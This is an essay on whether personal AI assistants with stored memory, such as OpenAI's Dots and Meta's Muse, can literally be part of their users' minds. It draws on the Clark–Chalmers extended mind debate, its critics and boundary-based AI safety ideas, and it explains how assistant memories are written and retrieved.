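# AI Assistants as Parts of Their Users' Extended Minds

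## Personal AI assistants and the question they raise

A personal AI assistant is software that keeps a lasting record of one person's affairs, uses it to answer their questions, and acts through their email, calendar and payment accounts. It is built on a large language model, a system that is trained on huge amounts of text and writes and reasons in ordinary language. Since the 1990s, philosophers have argued over whether an outside object such as a notebook can literally be part of someone's mind. Assistants make the dispute more pressing because they hold far more than a notebook, do some of the user's thinking, and run on a company's computers.

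Noreen is an invented user in late 2026, but products already on sale can do everything her assistant does. She is a freelance translator from Portuguese in Baltimore, and in September she connected the assistant to her mail, calendar and bank card. She tells it what she used to write down, including the 18 cents a word a museum agreed to pay, which publisher she will no longer work for and why, and when her father takes his pills. When a client writes, the assistant drafts a reply in a style close to her own. It also sends out her invoices once she approves them. By December she has given up her paper diary, and if the museum rings about her rate, she looks it up in the assistant and reads out the answer without questioning it.

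Suppose an intruder gets into the record one night and changes 18 to 15. On one description, the intruder has damaged a file that belongs to Noreen, and her beliefs stay the same until she next looks up the rate and reads the wrong number. On the other, the file was already part of her memory, so her belief about her rate changed when the file did, while she was asleep. Both descriptions include the same physical events, but they place the boundary of Noreen's mind differently.

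### What the assistants of late 2026 do

OpenAI launched its assistants, called Dots, on September 29, 2026. Each Dot works from its own cloud computer and can reach more than 4,000 apps (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*). With permission, it can also work directly on its user's laptop. At first, only subscribers to expensive plans had Dots. On December 2, OpenAI opened them to its $20-a-month tier and to users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases on its own initiative, within the accounts its user has opened to it.

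Meta's rival, Muse, came out in the United States on September 8. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, likens it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control a person's email, calendar or health information on command. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, writes that it keeps working after the user closes the app, remembers preferences between sessions and makes unprompted suggestions. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, an Associated Press story on ABC News (2026), says such delegation could in theory go as far as the agent working out how the user would probably want to answer a coworker's message and sending the reply without human involvement.

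CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts within a month and a half. Having an account doesn't mean relying on it as Noreen does, and Meta's internal data better reflect regular use. Some weeks after the launch, The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* described data showing that, each week, more than 3 million people prompted Muse at least once and more than 4 million used it in some way. So about a quarter of the weekly users got some use out of Muse without prompting it.

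Riley reports that an early tester of Dots, a writer or something similar, had forgotten to bill a publication, and that his Dot noticed, prepared the invoice and held it for his approval. OpenAI calls the search for such tasks "proactive research". During this research, the Dot can read its owner's apps but cannot send or change anything. Users can still come to trust a Dot quickly. *OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026) describes a Dot that began with access only to its own virtual computer and requested permissions one at a time, as tasks required them. Within days, Voorhees was using it more and more.

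### The parts of an assistant

Noreen talks about her assistant as one thing. To decide what belongs to her mind, it is better to consider the assistant's parts separately, since an argument that works for one part may fail for another.

The model does the writing and reasoning. Noreen shares it with a great many strangers, and her provider can replace it without changing anything else. OpenAI did roughly this in the fall of 2026. Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra at launch. Forlini reports that in November OpenAI began routing tasks to models that use less computing power, starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, and then released two newer ones, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. By OpenAI's own measure, Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. Owners kept the same Dot, but the model behind it could change from one errand to the next.

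The stored memory is the record about a user that the assistant keeps and uses in later conversations. Noreen's includes the 18 cents, the publisher and the pills, and unlike the model, it is almost entirely about her. Muse stores each user's data alongside the agent on a virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from other users' machines).

When the model composes an answer, it receives only the few stored items that the retrieval step selects. A stored item can therefore be accurate and still have no effect on the answer because the retrieval step didn't select it. If that happens to the note about the publisher, the assistant may draft a friendly acceptance for Noreen. A later section covers how providers write and retrieve these records.

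The interface is whatever Noreen sees, types into or talks to. Dots answer in ChatGPT, Slack and Teams, and the context carries over from one to another, so no single interface seems essential. But the interface limits what a user can retrieve. Voorhees found that search did not cover the conversation with a Dot, so a user had to scroll back through the day's conversation to find something the Dot had produced that morning.

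The provider is a company and so not strictly a component, but it controls all of the components. Any action by a Dot that could affect a user's accounts or share information must first pass an automatic review, and a monitoring system can pause or stop the agent. Meta places a system called Sentinel between Muse and the internet. Sentinel treats permission to read separately from permission to write, and it stops for the user's approval before any consequential action. These protections are sensible, but they also mean that someone other than Noreen has some control over every path into and out of her record, which is not the case with a paper notebook. At Muse's launch, Meta announced a confidential version, due later in 2026, whose workspace Meta could not observe. Constantin points out that until it ships, Meta's promise to keep conversations away from its advertising systems is a policy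 that no technical barrier enforces.

### Minds that include outside things

The *extended mind thesis* is the claim that things outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind when they play the right role in thinking. Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed it in 1998, using the example of Otto, whose notebook serves as his memory. They also set conditions on trust and access, which the next section examines. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark claims that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems, partly biological and partly not. The rival view, *embedded cognition*, is that people depend heavily on their tools but the tools are not parts of their minds. Both sides can agree that Noreen would do her job worse without her assistant, but they disagree about constitution, meaning whether the assistant is part of her thinking or only one of its causes.

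OpenAI's *Introducing dots* has the heading "Dots are an extension of you". The Japanese version, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), instead uses *bunshin*, a word for a double or other self, and promises that a Dot will learn its user's preferences, way of thinking and standards of work. Advertising can't settle the philosophical question, but the two headings make different claims. An extension of Noreen would be part of her, while a double would be a second thing that resembles her, and resemblance alone would not make it part of her.

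Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, argues that a system can pass from the second condition to the first. An assistant starts as a model of its user's thinking and, through long use, becomes part of that thinking. Zhao sets three requirements. The user and assistant must adapt to each other for at least six months. The assistant must perform the mental function about as well as the user does, in both familiar and new cases. Changes in the assistant must also cause changes in what this particular user then thinks or does. Zhao's theory includes a five-level scale, with a notebook at the bottom as mere storage. This is surprising, because Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto's notebook was part of his mind. Personal AI assistants are at the third level from the bottom, where Zhao says tool use ends and integration begins.

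That placement looks generous. Dots and Muse both launched in September 2026, so by early December no user of either, including Noreen, could have met the six-month minimum. The two studies of mutual adaptation that Zhao relies on did not measure all of its conditions together, as Zhao acknowledges. The theory also openly assumes functionalism, the view that a process is mental because of what it does, not what it is made of, so a reader who rejects functionalism need not accept the theory.

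### Mutual information

Zhao's measure of how closely user and assistant have adapted to each other is *mutual information*, which also turns up in attempts to define an agent's boundary statistically. It is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y.

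Let X be the result of a fair coin toss. Before anyone looks, the uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If Y is a friend's accurate note of the result, reading it removes all the uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If Y is instead the toss of a separate coin, knowing it leaves the uncertainty about X unchanged, so the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0. If the friend writes down the wrong result one time in ten, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

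By this measure, Noreen's stored memory carries a lot of information about her. But so would a burglar's photocopy of it, and nobody would consider the photocopy part of her mind. Mutual information shows that two things are related, but not why. Zhao's causal requirement addresses this by testing whether altering the assistant changes Noreen's later thinking in a way that it would not change other people's. The photocopy fails this test because altering it has no effect on her.

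### Boundaries that deserve protection

Separate work in AI safety starts from what powerful AI systems should leave alone. In this literature, a *boundary*, or membrane, separates an agent's interior from its environment and channels influence in both directions. *Agent membranes and causal distance* (Lakin, 2024) gives the examples of a bacterium that controls what passes through its membrane, a nation that defends its borders, and a person who protects their mental integrity by filtering the information that enters and leaves their mind. The sense of mental integrity that matters for Noreen is a person's claim not to have their mind altered without consent.

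Lakin quotes the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, who wants to treat boundaries as "more fundamental than preferences". If safety is based on preferences, an AI system has to work out what Noreen wants, and may get it wrong or decide that she would be happier with different wants, whereas a system that respects her boundary leaves her decisions to her. Lakin proposes to measure breaches of a boundary by *infiltration*, roughly the information that enters an agent without passing through its channels of perception and action. Critch's formal definition comes later, with the safety rules.

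All of this assumes that somebody knows where the boundary is. Lakin's example for a person is the skin. With this *narrow boundary*, drawn around Noreen alone, the intruder's false 15 reaches her through her eyes when she reads it, so she is deceived but nothing bypasses her senses. With a *wide boundary*, drawn around Noreen and her assistant together, the same edit happens inside the boundary, past everything she uses to screen what she takes in. Lakin compares a computer system's access permissions to a membrane but does not discuss personal assistants, so applying the idea to Noreen's case is an inference.

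### The argument in four steps

Put together, the two lines of thought yield an argument:

1. Some assistants are parts of their users' minds.
2. The boundary that deserves protection encloses the whole mind.
3. Interfering without consent with what lies inside that boundary violates the person.
4. So tampering with such an assistant violates its user.

Zhao defends something close to step 1, and Lakin's essay provides material for steps 2 and 3. Neither draws the conclusion, so the full argument is again an inference from their work. If tampering means interference without consent, anyone who accepts the three premises has to accept step 4. Breaking into Noreen's account and falsifying her rate is wrong on any view of the mind, including one that rejects step 4. The argument affects only whether the intrusion counts as an injury to her property and privacy or to Noreen herself.

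The conclusion also applies only to what counts as part of the user's mind under step 1. If Noreen's stored memory qualifies and the model does not, then changing the 18 violates her but replacing the model does not. If the model qualifies too, then OpenAI's change of models in November altered part of the minds of an unknown number of Dots users, none of whom may have noticed. Most people will find that hard to believe, which is some reason to doubt either that the model is part of the user's mind or that step 3 holds without exceptions.

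Step 1 needs the most work. "The extended mind argument and its critics" covers the standard an outside resource has to meet. "Memories that an assistant keeps for its user" applies that standard to the stored memory and the retrieval step, and "Delegated reasoning and assistants that act unprompted" applies it to the model. "Statistical tests for where a person ends" is relevant to both steps 1 and 2, because a purely statistical boundary might enclose more or less than a mind. "How boundary-based safety rules change if the assistant counts as part of the user" covers step 2. "Altering, reading or withdrawing a person's assistant" and "Manipulation through an assistant's answers" cover step 3. In the second of these, the interference comes from the assistant itself, which step 1 would place inside the person.

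## The extended mind argument and its critics

We need a standard to decide whether Noreen's assistant is part of her mind, like her memories, or separate from it, like a burglar's photocopy of her records. The usual starting point is the standard Clark and Chalmers proposed in *The extended mind* (1998). They explain in a footnote that Clark's name comes first because he believed the thesis more firmly.

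Clark and Chalmers argue that thinking can run through objects outside the body. They also make the bolder claim that such objects can hold some of a person's beliefs. A reader could accept the first claim without the second. They don't extend either claim to conscious experience, which they allow may well depend on the brain alone. But they point out that much mental work is unconscious, including much of what goes into retrieving a memory or producing a sentence.

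### Thinking with a button

In the video game Tetris, shapes fall and the player must turn each one to fit a gap below. Clark and Chalmers compare three ways of working out whether a shape will fit. The player can rotate it in her imagination, press a button that rotates it on the screen, or, in the future, perhaps use a brain implant that rotates the image as fast as the button does. The implant's rotation would seem to be as much a part of her thinking as the imagined one. But the button does the same computation outside her skull, and anyone who excludes it because of its location assumes what is in dispute.

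Real players do use the button this way. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape through 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds with the button (200 to select it and 100 for the turn) and about 1,000 to imagine. They also found that players often turn a shape to find out whether it fits, not just to position it. Kirsh and Maglio call this an *epistemic action*, one that changes the world to make a mental task easier.

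The *parity principle* generalises from the game. It holds that a process outside the head is cognitive if we would count it as cognitive were it done inside the head. The head need not be human. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later set of replies to critics, Clark imagines a Martian born with the rotating machinery in its skull. Most people would readily call what the Martian does mental rotation, even though human brains do nothing like it.

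One objection is that a person's real mental resources go everywhere with her, while the button stays with the console. Clark and Chalmers partly agree. They say a resource has to be reliably available but doesn't have to be inside the body, and they mention the engineer who always had a slide rule hanging from his belt. They add that it doesn't have to be available every minute, since brains also lose some abilities during sleep or after too much to drink.

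### Otto's notebook

They use a different example for beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. She believed it was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Philosophers call such a belief *standing*, and they call a belief *occurrent* while the person is consciously thinking of it.

Otto has Alzheimer's disease. He carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns, and looks things up when he needs them. He too hears about the exhibition, finds the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street. According to Clark and Chalmers, even before he looked up the address, he also believed that the museum was there, and his belief was in the notebook.

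The philosopher Brie Gertler, who rejects this conclusion, has set out the reasoning in numbered steps. A shortened form of the version that appears in Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, is:

1. The entries in Otto's notebook play the same part in explaining what he thinks and does as standing beliefs in a brain.
2. Standing beliefs in a brain are part of a person's mind.
3. Whatever plays the same explanatory part as something in a person's mind is also in that person's mind.
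4. So the entries in Otto's notebook are part of his mind.

To support premise 1, Clark and Chalmers imagine Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inward but once mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum is on 51st Street. Otto will walk to 53rd Street and Twin Otto to 51st. The natural explanation is that they have different beliefs about where the museum is, and before they check their notebooks, the only difference between them is in the notebooks.

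Many people reply that Otto at first believes only that the address is in his notebook, and forms a belief about the street when he reads it. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step". One could describe Inga the same way: she believes that her memory holds the address, consults her memory, and then believes that the museum is on 53rd Street. Nobody does, because the extra belief explains nothing. Otto is just as used to his notebook, so the extra belief isn't needed to explain what he does either.

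Other differences between Otto and Inga seem shallow to Clark and Chalmers. A thief could take Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Looking up an entry is slow, but a woman whose memory was poorly connected to the rest of her brain would still have beliefs. Otto has to see the page, whereas Inga sees nothing when she remembers. But the cyborg in *The Terminator* sees what he recalls displayed across his field of vision, and it is still his memory.

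### The trust-and-glue conditions

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's notebook, unlike many others, a clear case of an extended mind. He uses it constantly, rarely acting on a matter it covers without consulting it. He can get at the information easily. He automatically endorses what he finds. He also consciously endorsed each entry in the past, and it is there because he did. These are the *trust-and-glue conditions*. Clark and Chalmers are less sure about past endorsement, because people might acquire beliefs from subliminal perception or from tampering with their memory.

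That doubt matters for Noreen's case, because she never accepted the figure of 15 cents. Suppose her stored memory meets the other conditions, a question for the next section. If past endorsement is necessary, the intruder destroyed her belief that her rate is 18 cents without replacing it. If it isn't, her belief changed from 18 cents to 15 while she slept. Clark and Chalmers themselves raise the case of a tampered notebook, but decline to give a categorical answer.

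Clark keeps only the conditions of constant use, easy access and automatic endorsement, and applies them to some examples. A brain implant meets them, but a book in his home library doesn't. Google on a phone also fails, because people don't, or shouldn't, believe whatever it turns up. The conditions come in degrees, and Clark and Chalmers accept that some borderline cases may have no definite answer. For instance, the more often someone acts without opening her personal organiser, the less clearly its contents count as her beliefs.

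Other people can qualify too, at least in principle. In an unusually interdependent couple, one partner might do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. Clark and Chalmers also mention a secretary, an accountant, a collaborator, and the waiter at a favourite restaurant who knows what a regular customer likes. These are the 1998 article's closest examples to Noreen's assistant, because these people do some thinking of their own. Clark later held that other people meet the conditions only in rare cases.

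Clark and Chalmers also apply their argument to the self. They think a person's standing beliefs are part of who she is, so if some of Otto's are in his notebook, Otto himself is a combination of a living body and a notebook. In a single sentence near the end, they add that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with the person, but they don't work out in which cases.

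### How much a notebook is like a memory

Premise 1, that Otto's entries play the same explanatory role as beliefs in a brain, has drawn the most varied criticism. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa point to psychological findings that people tend to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and that they group items into chunks. Notebooks, photo albums and tattoos share no such patterns. In *The bounds of cognition* (2001), they put the chances of finding interesting laws that cover how people use all these things at "slim to none".

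Robert Rupert, a leading defender of embedded cognition, similarly argues that supposed cases of extended memory differ from brain memory in small but crucial ways, and so fail the extended mind theorists' own standard, as Kaplan (2012) reports in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*. Terry Dartnall complained to Clark that ink just sits on the page, while biological memories are active and change even when nobody is recalling them.

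Clark accepts the differences but denies that they matter. He thinks it is enough that Otto generally trusts the information and that it guides his reasoning and choices in roughly the usual ways. Processes inside the head also differ from one another. Consciously seeing something and using sight to guide a quick movement may involve quite different computations, yet both belong to the mind. Someone who memorises a Latin poem without understanding it may have to recite from the start to reach the sixth line, but she still remembers the poem.

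So premise 1 is true on a coarse description of what memory does and false on a fine one. Kaplan seems right that neither side gives an independent reason for preferring its level of detail. A psychologist predicting which items people will forget needs the fine description, while the coarse one is enough to explain why Otto turned into 53rd Street. It is hard to see why either purpose should decide what Otto's mind contains.

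Kim Sterelny's objection, which Clark quotes at length, is about trust. Sterelny agrees that people think better with what he calls epistemic artefacts, such as diaries and compasses. But he regards them as scaffolding around the mind, and he believes using them gives the brain more to do. The parts of a body evolved to cooperate, so signals between them need little checking. Diaries, however, lie in a shared space where others can deceive and sabotage, so people have to be on guard when they take information from it.

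*Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems* (Heersmink, 2014) describes a mild case of such sabotage in an Australian television advertisement for smartphones. A parent shops from a list on a phone while a child at home adds things to it from the desktop computer.

Clark turns Sterelny's point into a test of whether a source is part of someone's mind. People treat a source much as they treat their own memory unless they are on guard against it, in which case they treat it as part of the outside world. If someone tampered with Otto's notebook, and Otto noticed and started checking his entries, the notebook would stop being part of his mind. If he has no such worry, the notebook is probably secure enough.

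The reply has the awkward consequence that, all else being equal, a credulous person will have a more extended mind than a careful one. Noreen reads her rate off the screen without questioning it. If she started checking it against her old contracts, she would be less likely to quote the wrong price, but the case for counting her assistant as part of her mind would be weaker, even though it would hold the same records.

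### Whether stored beliefs belong to the mind

Gertler accepts that Otto's notebook has the same status as beliefs stored in a brain, and concludes that neither is part of the mind in the strict sense. She rejects premise 2 because, in her view, only occurrent states are mental without qualification. Stored beliefs are mental in a secondary way, because they can become occurrent or shape occurrent thoughts.

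Part of her case is that Otto's notebook helps explain his walk only by giving him a conscious belief about the address. If Twin Otto misread his handwritten 51 as a 53, he would walk to 53rd Street. Once he has a conscious belief about the address, she argues, the entry makes no further difference to what he does.

Gertler's argument from introspection starts from the common idea that people can know their own minds in a way nobody else can. Suppose Otto has a twin brother, Ingo, with the same disease, and the two share a notebook and trust each other's entries as much as their own. If the entries are beliefs, the brothers share the same beliefs, and each can look up what the other believes as easily as what he himself believes. To Gertler, this suggests that the notebook is outside both their minds.

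She also imagines a woman called Elsa who once invited a demon to control her thoughts, mistaking it for a virtuous creature. The demon never leaves, and Elsa receives beliefs from it without effort or resistance. It therefore satisfies the trust-and-glue conditions, including past endorsement if blanket permission is enough. Yet if Elsa wonders whether something outside her is controlling her thoughts, the answer should surely be yes.

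Clark responds to the worry about access by arguing that privacy is a contingent feature of biological memory. If scientists found a way for other people to read his memories, the memories would still be his. Before Gertler wrote, Clark and Chalmers had also objected that views like hers shrink the self to a bundle of passing states with nothing to hold it together over time. Gertler offers what she calls only a sketch, comparing those states to cars from one factory, which belong together because of where they came from, though the factory itself is not a car.

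Gertler's view is consistent but hard to accept. It implies that if a surgeon removed the address from Inga's brain while she slept, nothing in her mind, strictly speaking, would have changed. Nor does the view support those who want to exclude Otto's notebook by drawing the mind's boundary at the skull, because Gertler draws it well inside.

### Causes and parts

Under premise 3, anything that plays the right role is part of the mind. Adams and Aizawa suspect a faulty inference here, from the fact that Otto's notebook affects his thinking to the claim that it is part of his thinking. In later work they named this the coupling-constitution fallacy. They point out that the nerve cells leading into a muscle are closely connected to it but are not part of it.

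In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not Fred) and Maher use a game of chess to illustrate the distinction between parts and causes. The board and pieces are parts of the game. The pizza the players eat may give them the energy to move the pieces, but it is only a cause. Adams and Maher don't think that Clark and Chalmers confuse the two. The 1998 argument holds that Otto and the notebook together make up a larger system, in which the notebook does the job of a memory. It doesn't conclude that the notebook is part of Otto's mind just because the two are closely connected.

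They admit that this doesn't explain what makes a system a thinking one. A bungee jumper and his cord also form a tightly connected system, but nobody supposes that he thinks with the cord.

Adams and Aizawa argue that cognition requires a kind of meaning that doesn't depend on convention. Thoughts have this kind of meaning, they say, but the marks "53rd Street" on a page mean something only because people follow a convention. Clark doubts that the distinction is sharp, and argues that it wouldn't exclude the notebook from the mind anyway. Someone who solves a problem by picturing overlapping circles is thinking, even though it is only by convention that the overlap stands for what two groups have in common. Clark also imagines Martians who store pictures of printed words in their brains and read them later. Those pictures, he argues, would surely be part of their memory.

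Clark quotes the critics as admitting that it is unclear how far every cognitive state must have meaning of its own. Kaplan adds that no theory of how brain states get such meaning is widely accepted, so having such meaning is a poor test to apply to anything else. The objection may still succeed if someone produces such a theory, but for now it relies on a distinction that nobody can apply with confidence to a disputed case.

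Keith Butler proposes instead that the mind is whatever makes the final decision, and he argues that Otto's brain controls his choices while the notebook doesn't. But Clark points out that most of the brain would fail this test too. If only the frontal lobes made the final decision, only they would be the mind, and everything a person remembers would lie outside it. Control becomes a harder problem when the outside resource starts tasks on its own, as a later section on delegated reasoning explains.

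### Too much mind

Even if each premise survives criticism, the conclusion may count too much as part of the mind. Carter and Kallestrup (2018) trace this worry to Rupert and illustrate it in *Extended circularity* with a man called Telo, who has a normal memory and keeps a phone book in his desk drawer so that he needn't learn everyone's number. It seems absurd to say that Telo remembers the whole phone book. He may fail the condition of easy access because he doesn't carry the book around, but the story could be changed so that he meets it. The condition of past endorsement would still exclude almost every number, which gives defenders of the thesis a good reason to keep it.

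Under embedded cognition, Rupert's alternative, the phone book is a tool that Telo's mind uses. Rupert counts something as part of a mind if it belongs to an integrated system, meaning a set of capacities that stays together over time and works in different combinations on many tasks. A person's sight, attention and memory form such a set. The Tetris button clearly lies outside it, because it does one job in one game. Otto's notebook is a harder case for Rupert, since Otto carries it all day and uses it for nearly everything.

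Carter and Kallestrup would tighten the conditions instead. They borrow a well-known example of a man who doesn't know he has an implant that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. He accepts these beliefs automatically, yet most philosophers deny that he knows how warm it is. To rule out such cases, they require a user to have good grounds for regarding the resource as reliable. Otto would struggle to meet this requirement, because his memory is too poor to keep track of how often the notebook has been right, and he can't use the notebook as evidence of its own reliability.

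Noreen, whose memory works, could keep track. But the difficulty mainly concerns whether Otto *knows* where the museum is. The 1998 argument requires only that he have a belief about its location, and people have plenty of beliefs that fall short of knowledge.

### Three tests

Many later defenders of the thesis stopped trying to show that outside resources resemble the brain. Heersmink credits John Sutton with the *complementarity principle*, which says that the outside parts of a thinking system can work quite differently from the inside ones. Tools are often useful because they do what brains do badly. A page, for example, keeps fixed what a brain would blend and revise. The principle answers the complaint that ink is unlike neurons, but it does not show that the page is part of anyone's mind, since a believer in embedded cognition can agree that page and brain complement each other. It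 also includes no rule about what counts as a part, so the boundary has to be found in some other way. Heersmink thinks the principle is better without such a rule, because so many things complement the brain.

Kaplan uses a test called *mutual manipulability* from the philosopher of science Carl Craver, who based it on how neuroscientists identify the parts of a mechanism. Something is part of the mechanism behind an activity if changing it changes the activity and starting the activity changes it. For example, people's reaching movements changed when experimenters roughly doubled or halved the pull of gravity, but reaching for a cup does not change gravity, so gravity is a background condition rather than part of the mechanism. By contrast, a tuna makes small whirlpools with its tail and pushes off against them. These count as part of how it swims because they affect its swimming and its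 swimming affects them.

Kaplan provisionally counts Otto's notebook as part of his mind. A wrong address in it would send Otto to the wrong street, and giving him something to remember would lead him to write in it. This is convincing for tasks in which Otto writes. When he only looks up an address, though, the page doesn't change, much like the wall a gecko climbs, which Kaplan counts as background. Even if the notebook failed the test, it could still be part of Otto's mind, because Kaplan offers the test as a sufficient condition, not a necessary one.

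A pocket calculator does better on the test of mutual manipulability. A fault in its circuits changes the answer its user reaches, and giving her a sum to do changes the state of its circuits once she starts pressing keys. But the same is true of a calculator she borrows from a stranger for half a minute. Mutual manipulability seems to pick out what takes part in a task, and a borrowed calculator can take part in a sum without becoming part of the borrower. Krickel also concludes, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, that the test can't settle by itself whether cognition extends.

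Palermos (2013), in *Loops, Constitution, and Cognitive Extension*, sets a stricter requirement. An object counts as part of the user's mind only if the two continuously affect each other, each responding to what the other has just done. Palermos expects this rule to exclude shopping lists and directory services. It would probably exclude Otto's notebook too, at least when he writes an address on Monday and reads it on Thursday. A single sum on a calculator is also too brief an exchange, but an hour of work in which each result determines the next calculation comes closer to meeting the requirement.

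So a supporter of the extended mind has a rule that may exclude its most famous example, Otto's notebook. Zhao's scale also casts doubt on that example, since it ranks notebooks lowest. However, the two tests may differ less than they seem to. *From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* treats mutual manipulability as one form of this continuous feedback, in which case Kaplan would have to be stricter about Otto.

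Heersmink gives up on a sharp line. He describes eight *dimensions of integration*, each a matter of degree:

| Dimension | What varies | Otto's notebook | An accountant's calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow | Whether information passes one way, both ways or in a continuing loop | Both ways, with gaps between | Both ways, sometimes in a loop |
| Reliability | How dependably the user can get at it | High | High at work |
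| Durability | How long and how often they are paired | Years, all day | Years, in short bursts |
| Trust | How readily the user believes it | High | High |
| Procedural transparency | How little attention it takes to operate | Little | Little, after practice |
| Informational transparency | How easily the user understands it | Easily | Easily |
| Individualization | How far it is fitted to one user | Very far | Hardly at all |
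| Transformation | How far it changes the user's own abilities | Depends on the user's history | Depends on the user's history |

These rough ratings apply Heersmink's scheme to the two examples. The notebook scores higher, mostly because it holds one man's information, while the accountant could replace her calculator with another of the same model and hardly notice. A calculator that someone uses twice a year would score far lower than hers. Heersmink doesn't say how high a score makes something part of a mind, and he thinks there is a grey area between embedded and extended systems. *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems* proposes combining his dimensions with Kaplan's test. An AI system would then have to pass the test and be highly integrated with its user, a requirement that would at least exclude the borrowed calculator.

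In *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues (2018) consider it outdated to argue over whether a tool is part of the mind, because scientists can study how people and tools work together without deciding where the mind stops. This approach is sensible for research but less useful to Noreen, because the four-step argument about tampering fails at the start if her assistant is not part of her mind.

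### Dependence without extension

Failing there would not make the tampering trivial. Kaplan observes that most critics of extended cognition readily grant that what happens in the brain may depend on things outside it. A modest inference from that concession is that the dependence can matter a great deal morally. Burning Otto's notebook would leave him unable to keep an appointment or find the museum. A critic can call that a grave wrong to Otto, and much worse than burning a novel he was halfway through, without believing that the notebook was part of his mind.

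Gertler has particular reason to agree, because on her account even the memories stored in Inga's brain are outside Inga's mind in the strict sense. Nobody would think that excused a surgeon who erased them. If Gertler is right about where the mind ends, some things outside it deserve as much protection as anything inside it.

The difference between dependence and constitution still matters when a change never reaches the person. Suppose the intruder alters Noreen's rate at two in the morning and puts it back at three, before she sees the change. If all that matters is how much she depends on the record, he has invaded her privacy but not damaged her memory, whereas if the record was part of her memory, he damaged her memory for an hour.

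## Memories that an assistant keeps for its user

The stored memory is the part of the assistant that most plausibly belongs to Noreen's mind, because it does for her roughly what the notebook does for Otto. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) reports that OpenAI's personalization lead, Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, likened the first version of ChatGPT's memory to a personalized notebook. Later versions are much less like a notebook.

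### How entries get in

OpenAI's first memory feature, from April 2024, kept a list of short notes. ChatGPT wrote them during a conversation, usually on a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, added in 2025, that reviews a user's chats and composes memories from them. The company calls this process dreaming, and in June 2026 it rebuilt the whole memory system on it. Dreaming also revises old entries as time passes, so a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went.

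Claude, Anthropic's assistant, used to write a daily summary of each user's chats. Since August 2026, it has saved separate topics during conversations, as Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains.

Google publishes more detail about how memory works in Memory Bank, a service that developers use to build their own assistants. According to Google Cloud's *Generate memories*, a language model first extracts facts from the conversation. It keeps only those that fit a list of topics, which by default are personal information, preferences, important events and outcomes, and explicit requests to remember or forget. It then compares each new fact with the existing entries and creates an entry, updates one, or deletes one that the new fact contradicts. If Noreen mentioned in November that the museum now pays 19 cents, the earlier figure of 18 would probably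 disappear from the current entries, whereas in her paper diary she would have crossed it out and could still have read it.

Users ask for very few of these memories. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories that 80 people donated. They searched the message that triggered each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", and found an explicit request behind only 84 entries, or 4%. ChatGPT had made the other 96% without being asked. A word search will miss some oddly phrased requests, but it would have to miss hundreds for users to account for a large share. These entries were also of the older kind, and Dreaming doesn't wait for a request, so the users' share has probably fallen since.

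Providers also decide what an assistant leaves out of its memory. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists health, religion and politics among the subjects that Claude leaves out unless the user opts in. Claude never stores financial account numbers or immigration status, even on request. An assistant like that might never record when Noreen's father takes his pills.

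### How entries come back out

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a common method of retrieval, software finds relevant stored text and gives it to the model along with the user's question. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) explain the method step by step in *ChatGPT, extended*, using the example of Digital Andy, a chatbot they built that draws on 58 of Andy Clark's publications to answer questions in his character.

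They cut the publications into passages. A separate model then turned each passage into a *vector*, a list of numbers (1,536 of them in this case) that works like a set of coordinates, so that passages with similar meanings get nearby positions. When someone asks a question, the same model turns the question into a vector too, and the software returns the passages closest to it. Google Cloud's *Fetch memories* gives ordinary straight-line distance as the measure for Memory Bank:

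d(q, m) = √((q₁ − m₁)² + (q₂ − m₂)² + … + (qₙ − mₙ)²)

Here q is the vector for the question and m is the vector for a stored entry. Suppose, with invented vectors of only two numbers, that Noreen's question about the museum's rate is at (0.8, 0.3). The entry about the rate is at (0.7, 0.4), the one about the publisher at (0.5, 0.6), and the one about the pills at (0.1, 0.9). Their distances from the question are about 0.14, 0.42 and 0.92. If the software returns the two closest entries, the model receives the ones about the rate and the publisher but not the one about the pills. Memory Bank returns three entries by default.

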